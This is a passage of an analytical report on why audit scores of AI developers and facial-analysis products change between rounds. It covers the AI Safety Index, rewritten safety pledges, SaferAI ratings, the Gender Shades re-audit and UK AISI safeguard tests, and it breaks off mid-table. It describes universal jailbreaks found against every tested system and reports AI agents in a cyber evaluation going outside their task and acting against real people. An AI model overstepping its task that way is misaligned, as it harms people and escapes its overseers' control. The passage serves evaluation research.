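Scores rose sharply in that round, by 0.65 points at DeepSeek, 0.50 at Z.ai, 0.32 at Google DeepMind and 0.21 at OpenAI. DeepSeek did not return the survey, so the survey can't explain its rise. Reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic law requires, so the new explanation may have earned DeepSeek credit for things it was already doing. But that can't fully account for its scores, because DeepSeek lost most of the gain in July 2026, when the explanation was still in the sheets.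 Reviewers may have become less willing to reward legal compliance. The July 2026 report says that DeepSeek's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership".

Comparisons with the first edition are even less exact, because between 2024 and July 2025 the number of experts fell from seven to six and the number of companies graded rose from six to seven. *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum, lists a C for Anthropic in the first edition and a D+ or lower for the other five companies. Google DeepMind's C− in the second edition was therefore an improvement. The headline of the institute's press release, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025), described the company's relative position, and a reader who saw only the headline could easily have assumed that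 its grade had fallen.

### When reviewers expect more

A grade can fall while a company's practice stays the same if reviewers come to expect more. The risk assessment grades from July 2026 may be an example. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+ on the same six indicators, even though the institute praised OpenAI's external testing and the breadth of its assessments. Reviewers objected that no company had run human uplift trials (experiments that measure how much a model helps people to cause harm) on the models under review, and that outside testers were not truly independent. The December report had already criticised Anthropic for not having such a trial and the industry for using testers who were not independent.

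Higher expectations are only one possible explanation. The July survey included more detailed questions about testers' financial ties to the companies, so reviewers may have learned something new. The companies were also testing more capable models, for which the same tests may no longer have been enough.

That last kind of strictness is right if the grade measures whether precautions are adequate to the danger, because the grade should then fall when models become more dangerous and precautions stay the same. The same fall is misleading if the grade measures whether the company has changed its practices. Reviewers give only one letter per domain, so a reader can't tell which they meant.

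Changes in the law may also raise reviewers' expectations. In July 2026 the institute added American state laws to the reference material in the evidence sheets, which already covered the European Union's code of practice for AI. It told reviewers that these rules do not set grading thresholds, but a reviewer may still give less credit for publishing a safety framework once California requires it.

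The institute's main protection is to give reviewers scales based on absolute standards instead of rankings, which should prevent one company's grade from falling because another has improved. But the scales can't keep reviewers' interpretation of the standards constant. If a scale required "rigorous" external testing for a B, for instance, a reviewer could interpret "rigorous" more strictly each year.

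Absolute scales also do not set the weight of each indicator, so reviewers choose their own. Suppose a company deserves a B on three of the four governance indicators and an F on the fourth. Equal weights give 2.25 points, but a reviewer who gives the F 40 per cent of the weight arrives at 1.8. This freedom may also explain why Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the same round that reviewers criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause development. They also judged its framework the most detailed, and each reviewer decided whether the detail or the weakened pledge mattered more.

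Some evidence suggests that the panel did not tighten its standards across the board. Doing so would have lowered every company's score, but the top three lost at most 0.07 points and no grade for existential safety fell. Any tightening was either small, confined to certain domains, or offset almost exactly by improvements at the leading companies. The published grades are not enough to tell which, but the current panel could find out by regrading a sample of the December evidence sheets.

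## Safety promises that are rewritten between rounds

Reviewers may expect more from one round to the next, but companies can change what they promise. Changes to promises matter most when an audit measures a company against its own commitments, because the company then writes the standard it has to meet. Some rewriting is normal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans to update the policy among the elements shared by the twelve safety frameworks it compares.

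Suppose a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, to publish the results, and to stop development if a model crosses a danger threshold before its protections are ready. In the first year, a model crosses the threshold and the company continues development. The auditor finds that the company kept two of its three promises and gives it a score of 67 per cent. The company then deletes the third promise and behaves the same way the next year. It scores 100 per cent against its current promises and 67 per cent against the original ones.

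The score rose from 67 to 100 only because the audit uses the company's promises as its indicators and the company deleted one of them. A reader who sees the two scores will probably conclude that the company has reformed. Other edits to the promises can have the same effect.

| Edit between rounds, with conduct unchanged | Score against current text | Score against original text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% (2 of 3) | 67% |
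| Deletes the broken promise | 100% (2 of 2) | 67% |
| Changes "will stop" to "may stop" | 100% (3 of 3) | 67% |
| Adds three promises that are easy to keep | 83% (5 of 6) | 67% |

Softening a promise is harder to notice than deleting it because the number of promises stays the same. But if a developer says only that it "may" do something, it doesn't break the promise by not doing it.

Scoring a company against the original text of its promises can be unfair. If the company had promised to use a particular test, and its models became too capable for that test to reveal anything, switching to a harder test would count as a broken promise. An auditor could instead judge each action against the text in force on that day. This would catch a company that broke a promise in March and deleted it in June, but would miss one that deleted the promise before doing the same thing. Readers therefore need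 the scores under both standards, along with a list of the edits and the company's reason for each.

### A text that companies could not edit

The voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 are a more stable standard than a company's own policy, because no single company can rewrite them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the original wording. They awarded a point only if a company's own publications, gathered up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. They did not use press reports or leaks.

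The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent) and Apple last with 4 (13 per cent), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

These scores could serve as the baseline for a second round, but the commitments are worded so vaguely that the two rounds would be hard to compare. One commitment, for instance, is to "advancing privacy", with no indication of how much is enough. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements (24.4 per cent), more than twice the rate in the 2025 transparency index. The noise calculation used for that index gives each company's score here a variance of 30 × 0.244 ÷ 2, or 3.7, and so a standard error of 1.9 points out of 30, or 6.4 percentage points. If a second round were equally noisy, a company's score would have to change by about 18 percentage points to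 stand out from the noise. The true margin is probably smaller, because the whole team discussed each disagreement.

A company could also lose points by launching a new product. Fourteen companies received full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, many of them because they made no models that generate either. If one of these companies released an image generator that didn't mark its images, it could lose up to four points, or 13 percentage points, even if it kept all its existing safeguards.

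The text also differed slightly between companies. The promises signed by seven companies in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then on the market. For the eight companies that signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each company on its flagship model, which will usually be a different model in the next round.

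### Why 5 of 16 and 8 of 13 are not a trend

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on all three.

A zero means the search found too little public evidence. The company may have had good security and not disclosed it, since it had promised the White House that it would protect its weights but had not promised to publish how. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

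The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The higher figure is impossible because only five companies scored above zero and none scored more than two of the three points, so the total can't exceed 10 of 48 points, or 20.8 per cent. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two points each, as Wang and colleagues report, and Amazon and Google scored one each, the average would be 16.7 per cent.

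A year later, the 2025 transparency index found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights. This does not necessarily mean that the share of companies disclosing something doubled from 31 per cent (5 of 16) to 62 per cent (8 of 13).

But only six companies are in both groups: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI. Four of the six, or 67 per cent, had already scored at least one point in the White House study, which is higher than the later figure for all 13 companies. The other ten White House signatories were not in the later index, and nine of them had scored zero. The apparent doubling could therefore come entirely from the change of companies.

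The questions and evidence also differed. Wang and colleagues looked for three practices in documents companies had already published. The transparency index gave a single point for describing security measures, and it prompted some companies to do so for the first time. Those new disclosures do not show that more companies were guarding their weights. To find a trend, someone would have to score the same six companies again on the three original questions.

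### Grading the promises themselves

Deleting a promise can raise a developer's compliance score, but it should lower a score for how strong the developer's promises are. SaferAI, the non-profit whose indicators the AI Safety Index uses for safety frameworks, publishes scores for the strength of promises.

SaferAI first rated companies' risk management on a scale out of five. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing those ratings, placed all companies far from "strong" risk management, which required a grade above four. By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to percentages. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes 65 criteria, each scored from 0 per cent (not mentioned in the framework) to 100 per cent (exemplary practice).

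Anthropic scored 35 per cent in that round, OpenAI 33, Meta 22 and Google DeepMind 20. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in the first ratings, from October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. However, SaferAI had also changed the evidence it used, from frameworks, research papers and model cards in the first ratings to frameworks alone in the second, partly to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish a lot of research, so their scores could have fallen even if their frameworks were just as good as before.

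SaferAI then committed to keeping its method fixed so that it could track companies over time. In December 2025 it scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

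One researcher scored three of the four areas (identifying, analysing and treating risks) and another scored the fourth, governance. Two others then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much independent scorers would disagree, because the reviewers had already seen the first scores. Two people scoring the White House commitments separately disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgements, and SaferAI's seven-step scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question.

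SaferAI's total score is also a poor way to detect a weakened promise. Outside validation of a company's risk models, for example, makes up 20 per cent of the score for risk modelling, which makes up 40 per cent of risk identification, which makes up 25 per cent of the total. It therefore counts for 2 per cent of the total, so a company whose score on it fell from 50 to 25 would lose half a point overall.

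The individual criteria are more informative, and SaferAI used them to track two companies that rewrote their frameworks during its analysis. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so.

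Google DeepMind made some of its danger thresholds vaguer. One had covered AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, but the new version compares the acceleration only with "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". An auditor could have checked whether a named council had met, but would find it much harder to show that the company had failed to consult an appropriate function.

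SaferAI warns that a framework may not match what the company does. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company may also simplify its public framework while strengthening its internal practices. These ratings are therefore good evidence of what a company has promised but weak evidence of how it behaves.

### The pledge to pause

Four leading developers once pledged to stop or hold back a model that became too dangerous for their protections. All four have since qualified or dropped that pledge.

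Anthropic's promise was the most explicit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the protections required at each. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains this commitment.

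Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

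Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers has moved from the company's own plans to the industry recommendations. Anthropic will follow these recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. An auditor could not check that condition from Anthropic's records alone.

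Critics object that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the promise had influenced important decisions and that the new policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility. This objection holds even if Anthropic is right about competition. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic could have foreseen the risk of falling behind rivals when it made the promise.

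However, the old pledge was less absolute than this dispute suggests. The version SaferAI graded already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments stayed the same or grew. GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish detailed risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, though the company describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and will grade its own progress. SaferAI, which criticised xAI and Google DeepMind for changing their frameworks without clear justification, credits Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length.

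OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards. In April 2025 the company added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Under the framework that SaferAI graded, OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

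Google DeepMind's pledge was looser from the start. In May 2024 it said that if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take additional measures. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, because protections at one company would do little for society on their own. A later version of the framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

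Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development of a model that reached its "critical" level of risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model could already enable the same scenario, Meta's model would not count as critical.

By July 2026 the AI Safety Index's reviewers had concluded that all four companies had weakened or eliminated their pledges, a practice the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Anthropic's own text confirms the change in its case. Whether the other three weakened their pledges depends on how much weight a reader gives to the original exceptions and to the newer clauses about competitors.

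Even an audit against the original text could miss these changes. A pledge to pause applies only if a model crosses the threshold before protections are ready. Suppose no model does so in either of two rounds, and the company deletes the pledge between them. The company has broken no promise, so its compliance score stays the same whichever text the auditor uses. An auditor would have to record the pledge as "not triggered" instead of "kept", and compare the two texts to notice the deletion.

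Frequent revision makes it harder to audit a developer against its own safety policy. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. An auditor reviewing the year to July 2026 would have had to work with six versions.

### What the law requires

Several laws now limit companies' freedom to depart from their published frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They must review it at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with their justification, within 30 days of the change. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

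*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. SB 53 does not require an annual outside audit or stop a company from weakening its framework. The invented company would probably have broken the law when it ignored its danger threshold in the first year. Once it had deleted the promise and published its reasons, it could have ignored the threshold legally. The published reasons would at least let an outsider work out the company's score against the original text.

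New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring that act and Illinois's SB 315. Of the three laws, only the Illinois one requires repeated outside audits, starting in January 2028. Its auditors must explain each deviation they find, but once a company deletes a promise, failing to keep it no longer counts as a deviation. Successive reports will be much easier to compare if auditors also list what the company has changed in its promises since the previous report.

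Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a changelog of revisions to their safety frameworks, giving the date of each change and explaining how and why they made it. At least once a year, they must also assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. METR (2025) has turned these duties into a model framework with sections for the changelog and for what each assessment should cover. The company carries out the assessment itself. The code does call for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but they test models rather than audit whether the company kept its promises.

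Under the code, a framework should also remain at least "state of the art". A company can't lower this minimum just by editing its own text, although it could fall if the whole industry weakened its commitments.

A legal audit may not cover the document the public has been following. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from it, including those of SB 53. An auditor could therefore find that the company fully complied with the legal document in the same year that it removed a major promise from the voluntary policy.

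## The facial analysis re-audit: improvement on the audited task

A developer can rewrite its own promises but not an outsider's test. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers ran such a test twice, fifteen months apart, on three companies' software for guessing people's gender from photographs. They used the same photographs and scoring both times. Neither the transparency index nor the AI Safety Index has held as much constant between rounds.

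### The photographs and the error rate

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. It was much closer to an even split between lighter and darker skin than two older collections of test photographs, in which about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers classed the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. Their percentages imply 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

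In 2017, Microsoft's software was right about 93.7 per cent of all the faces. Splitting the results this way showed that it was right about every lighter-skinned man but only 79.2 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

A subgroup's error rate is the percentage of its faces that the software labels with the wrong gender. Buolamwini and Gebru's figures fit only this definition, although they define the rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of faces labelled "female" that belong to men. The second round used the same percentage, so the two sets of results are comparable.

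### What changed between May 2017 and August 2018

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on new versions of the three products from the first audit, including Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos for the first time.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Gap between best and worst subgroup, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
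|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 points |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. The number misclassified fell from about 94 to 46 at IBM, from about 93 to 11 at Face++ and from about 56 to 4 at Microsoft. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate of any subgroup at every company, and IBM's software still misclassified about one in six of them. The error rate for lighter-skinned men had little room to fall, because no company had misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of them in 2017.

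Most other explanations for a changed score do not apply here. The photographs, the scoring and the three companies were the same in both rounds, and the researchers had ordinary customer access in both. Luck in the choice of photographs can't explain the change either, since the software classified the same people twice. The change must be a real improvement on this task unless the software skipped difficult faces or the companies prepared for these particular photographs.

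### Faces that the software did not find

The software has to find a face in a photograph before it can label the face as male or female. Raji and Buolamwini left undetected faces out of the error rate, which can make a product look better than it is. Suppose a product labels 100 women and gets 20 wrong. If a new version fails to find 10 of those 20 and labels the rest as before, its error rate falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent (10 out of 90), although it is no better at telling women from men.

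Omissions can also distort comparisons between subgroups. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) found that detection errors were generally more common for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine.

Undetected faces explain little of the improvement. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.52 per cent, which can't be a share of all 271, because four mistakes would give 1.48 per cent and five would give 1.85. It fits four mistakes among 263 or 264 women, which suggests that the software failed to detect seven or eight. Even if all of those count as mistakes, the error rate is at most 4.4 per cent, far below the 20.8 per cent of 2017. IBM's 16.97 per cent matches 46 mistakes out of 271, so its software probably detected everyone.

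Undetected faces matter far more with lower-quality photographs. Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Face*, ran 7,000 such pictures through Microsoft's software, which detected only 5,717 faces and gave the right gender for about 80 per cent of all the pictures. The error rate is about 20 per cent if undetected faces count as mistakes and about 2 per cent if they are left out. An auditor who counted them in one round and left them out in the next would report a tenfold improvement even if the product had not changed.

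### Could the companies have prepared for the test?

Raji and Buolamwini write that nobody had shared the benchmark publicly or with any company between the two rounds. If so, it was a held-out test, and no company could have lowered its error rate by training its software on the benchmark's 1,270 politicians.

The benchmark was not completely secret, though. *Gender Shades* offers it for download in a footnote on the first page, which is hard to reconcile with the later statement. The portraits came from public parliamentary websites, and the paper explained how to build a similar collection, which IBM did. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent on darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers measured 16.97 per cent. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident.

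A company might train its software on photographs similar to the benchmark's to game the audit or to fix the fault. Auditors can tell the difference by testing the products on other people. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, tested newer versions of Microsoft's and Amazon's software on both the benchmark and MORPH, a large set of American mugshot-style photographs. They also trained their own classifier without using the benchmark.

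| Software | Error on darker-skinned women, benchmark | Error on African-American women, MORPH |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Amazon | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Researchers' own classifier | 19.6% | 17.2% |

The researchers' own classifier did slightly better on MORPH, so MORPH was probably not the harder test, although one classifier is weak evidence of that. Microsoft did about equally well on both tests, which suggests that its improvement extended well beyond members of parliament. Amazon's error was twice as high on MORPH, as one would expect if its software had learned from the benchmark itself. Qiu and colleagues warn that this may have happened to commercial products by 2021. Both companies still made far more mistakes on African-American women than on white men, for whom their error on MORPH was at most 0.5 per cent.

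The apparent rise in Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women on the benchmark, from 1.5 per cent in 2018 to 4.1 per cent in 2021, may only reflect a change in scoring. In 2018, Microsoft's system made four mistakes on the 271 women and failed to detect seven faces. Counting both as errors gives 11, or 4.1 per cent, the same as the 2021 rate. Qiu and colleagues counted missing answers as errors on MORPH and may have done the same on the benchmark.

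### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Amazon and Kairos were included to show how companies performed without a prior audit. Their overall error rates in August 2018 were 8.66 and 6.60 per cent. IBM's had fallen to about 4.4 per cent by then, and those of Face++ and Microsoft were lower still. Amazon's and Kairos's rates were closer to the audited companies' 2017 rates, which ranged from about 6 to 12 per cent.

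It is tempting to credit the audit with the difference, but a causal estimate needs the change at both groups of companies:

effect of the audit = (change at audited companies) − (change at companies that nobody audited)

Neither Amazon nor Kairos has a 2017 result, so nobody knows how much their error rates changed. The published results are consistent with Amazon having made no progress or having improved substantially. If its error rate on darker-skinned women was already 31.4 per cent in 2017, it made no progress while its audited rivals improved a great deal. If the rate was 50 per cent, Amazon improved by 18.6 points without an audit, more than IBM improved with one.

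The companies also differed in ways unrelated to the audit. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked large, prominent providers. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news that police were using its technology, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study. Kairos's chief executive had published an article about the problem. If the publicity had already prompted Kairos to improve, comparing the originally audited companies with it would understate the audit's effect.

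The companies' conduct is better evidence of the audit's effect. The researchers sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii the results in December 2017, before naming the companies publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii after about 190. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. Microsoft said it had cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Outside measurements showed its error rate for darker-skinned women falling about fourteenfold, from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent. The audit very probably sped up these updates, although the results can't show how much the companies would have improved without it.

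Amazon disputed the follow-up paper's result. Its cloud-computing division, AWS, called the paper misleading in a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. VentureBeat reported that Amazon had tested an updated version of its software and found "no difference" in accuracy across ethnicities. Amazon also objected that the paper did not state a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which an answer is ignored.

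Both sides' figures could be correct, because Amazon had tested a newer version. The objection about thresholds is weaker. Like failed detection, a threshold removes the faces that are difficult for the software, and it would probably remove more darker-skinned women than any other group. In 2017, IBM's software gave confidence scores close to 100 per cent for lighter-skinned people, but its scores for darker-skinned women ranged from roughly 75 to 100 per cent.

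Amazon was more justified in distinguishing facial analysis, which describes a face, from facial recognition, which matches it to a person. Fewer mistakes about gender do not imply fewer false matches in a police search. A later US government study of 189 algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

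### Small gaps on gender, large gaps on age

In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues checked whether the improvement extended to other tasks. For *Saving Face* (2020), they collected 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each subgroup. They tested systems from Microsoft and Amazon, which had both already faced public audits of gender classification, and from Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had covered. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups, in percentage points.

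| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each subgroup had 400 photographs, so Microsoft's gap on gender is a difference of one photograph. On age, Microsoft and Amazon each did worst on darker-skinned women and had a gap of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that outsiders examine in public.

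Age may be harder to judge from a photograph than gender, which would produce larger gaps on age even if nobody had audited gender. Clarifai provides a check on this because nobody had publicly audited it on either task. Its gap was larger on gender than on age, the reverse of the pattern at Microsoft and Amazon. This favours narrow repair, because it suggests that age does not always produce the larger gap and that the celebrity photographs did not make gender easy for every product.

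Clarifai's small gap on age, however, partly reflects its low overall accuracy. It got only 55 per cent of ages right, and a product that does badly with everyone has less room for large differences between subgroups. Low accuracy can't fully explain the small gap, because Amazon got only 58 per cent right and still had a gap of 29 points.

The celebrities' ages also complicate the comparison. The lighter-skinned women were 32 on average, the darker-skinned women 37, the lighter-skinned men 39 and the darker-skinned men 41. Microsoft did best on lighter-skinned women, the youngest subgroup, so part of its gap may come from the difficulty of judging older faces. Age doesn't explain Amazon's gap well, because Amazon did best on lighter-skinned men, who were slightly older on average than the darker-skinned women it did worst on.

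Results on the other tasks are evidence against the simple view that companies repaired only what was audited. Microsoft's gap in naming celebrities was only 3.9 points, although the earlier audits had not covered that task. In detecting smiles, all three companies did worst on lighter-skinned men. Difficulty clearly varies by task, and Clarifai is only one company. Without results on age from before the first audit, nobody can tell how much of the contrast between gender and age the audits caused.

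Narrow repair still explains the small gender gaps better than task difficulty does. If Microsoft and Amazon had begun checking every feature on every subgroup, they would probably have noticed the 29-point gap on age. They may have known about it and been unable to fix it, but better scores on gender are not evidence that either company had begun such checks.

Raji and colleagues also question whether gender classification was the right task to improve. It excludes transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed, so making it more accurate may do little to reduce the harm it causes.

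### Later tests

Jaiswal and colleagues used the celebrity photographs again in 2021. The gaps on gender were still only 1 point at both Microsoft and Amazon. The gaps on age had narrowed to 16 points at Microsoft and 19 at Amazon, but this is not clear evidence of progress, because accuracy on age had also fallen, by 21 points at Microsoft and 17 at Amazon. Jaiswal and colleagues call this drop alarming. However, they accepted an estimate within four years of the true age, while the 2019 paper describes only an "8-year acceptance margin". If that meant eight years in either direction, the later test was twice as strict, which could explain both the lower accuracy and the narrower gaps.

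The stable results on gender are easier to interpret. However, the celebrity photographs came from a public dataset, and Raji and colleagues had predicted that companies would eventually train on them and make the test obsolete.

A repair may also be limited to the groups that auditors examined. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested two commercial products and found that each gave the right gender for only 85 per cent of men with Down syndrome. None of the earlier audits had reported results for this group.

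Some companies have also become harder to test. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019 and left the market the next year, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after the 2018 audit. When a company drops out, the average error can change even if no product does. In August 2018 the average error on darker-skinned women was 7.5 per cent across IBM, Microsoft and Face++. Without IBM it would have been 2.8 per cent.

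## Testing successive AI models: what better results say about the developer

The facial analysis products did the same narrow job in both rounds of testing. A chatbot or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) can change far more between rounds. A developer's newest model may search the web or write working software when the previous one could not. Auditors who test the newest model each year are therefore testing a different product, and its new abilities can change the results even if the developer takes as much care as before.

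Testers also improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to one model. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. A reader who saw only the two scores might have thought the second came from a more dangerous model. In a test of safeguards, better testers make the protections look weaker, so a flat trend can hide real progress.

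### Ten minutes, then seven hours

UK AISI tests safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer many different harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Its testers have found one for every system they have tested.

The institute compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. On the first system, the testers needed 10 minutes of expert time to find and exploit a publicly known weakness. On the second, they had to develop a new technique, which took more than 7 hours, or about 40 times as long.

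The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described safeguards as improving, with "huge strides". Computer Weekly described the increase in time as one "across multiple model generations". But the comparison covers only two systems, and UK AISI does not name them or say whether one developer made both. UK AISI also found that two recent models from different providers required very different amounts of expert time, again for biological misuse. A gap as large as 10 minutes to 7 hours might therefore appear between a careful developer and a careless one in the same month.

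Luck also matters when there are only two measurements. Suppose that the testers attacked each system once and that their chance of success was the same in every minute of work. If the two systems were equally strong, the chance that the second would last at least 42 times as long as the first would be 1 ÷ (1 + 42), or 2.3 per cent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the same assumptions about the testing give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the true ratio, so the figure of 40 is very imprecise. The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone spent discovering the public weakness.

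UK AISI has better evidence that developers deserve credit for strong safeguards. In results from a public attack competition, it found that a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that developers put into them. It also links the longer attack times to new layers of protection at several companies. A better result on a new model therefore probably reflects something the developer did.

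However, the developer may have done it for only one model and one danger. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and UK AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful request. Basic, widely available techniques still got past the safeguards of some recent systems. The institute warns that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and kinds of misuse testers choose.

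UK AISI's measure of success is also only loosely related to danger, because it records whether a model complied, not whether the answer was accurate or a novice could use it. The institute sometimes tests a version whose safeguards differ from the public version's. It also helps companies find and fix weaknesses, so a model that later resists its testers may have improved mainly on what the institute examined, as the facial analysis products did with their auditor.

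Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, provides more recent safeguard results. It estimates the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's protections. For biological misuse, the figure is 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These results can't extend UK AISI's comparison because a chance per attempt can't be converted into hours of expert work.

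UK AISI has changed the conditions of some of its tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had gone outside their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. If a later model does worse on the cyber tasks, it may be because it had less internet access.

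### More answers and more false ones

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audits leading chatbots every month. It asks them about false claims in the news and records whether they repeat the claims, correct them or decline to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025.

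The table adds NewsGuard's results for eleven chatbots from *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two Augusts, the share of corrections is 100 percent minus the other two shares.

| Response | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
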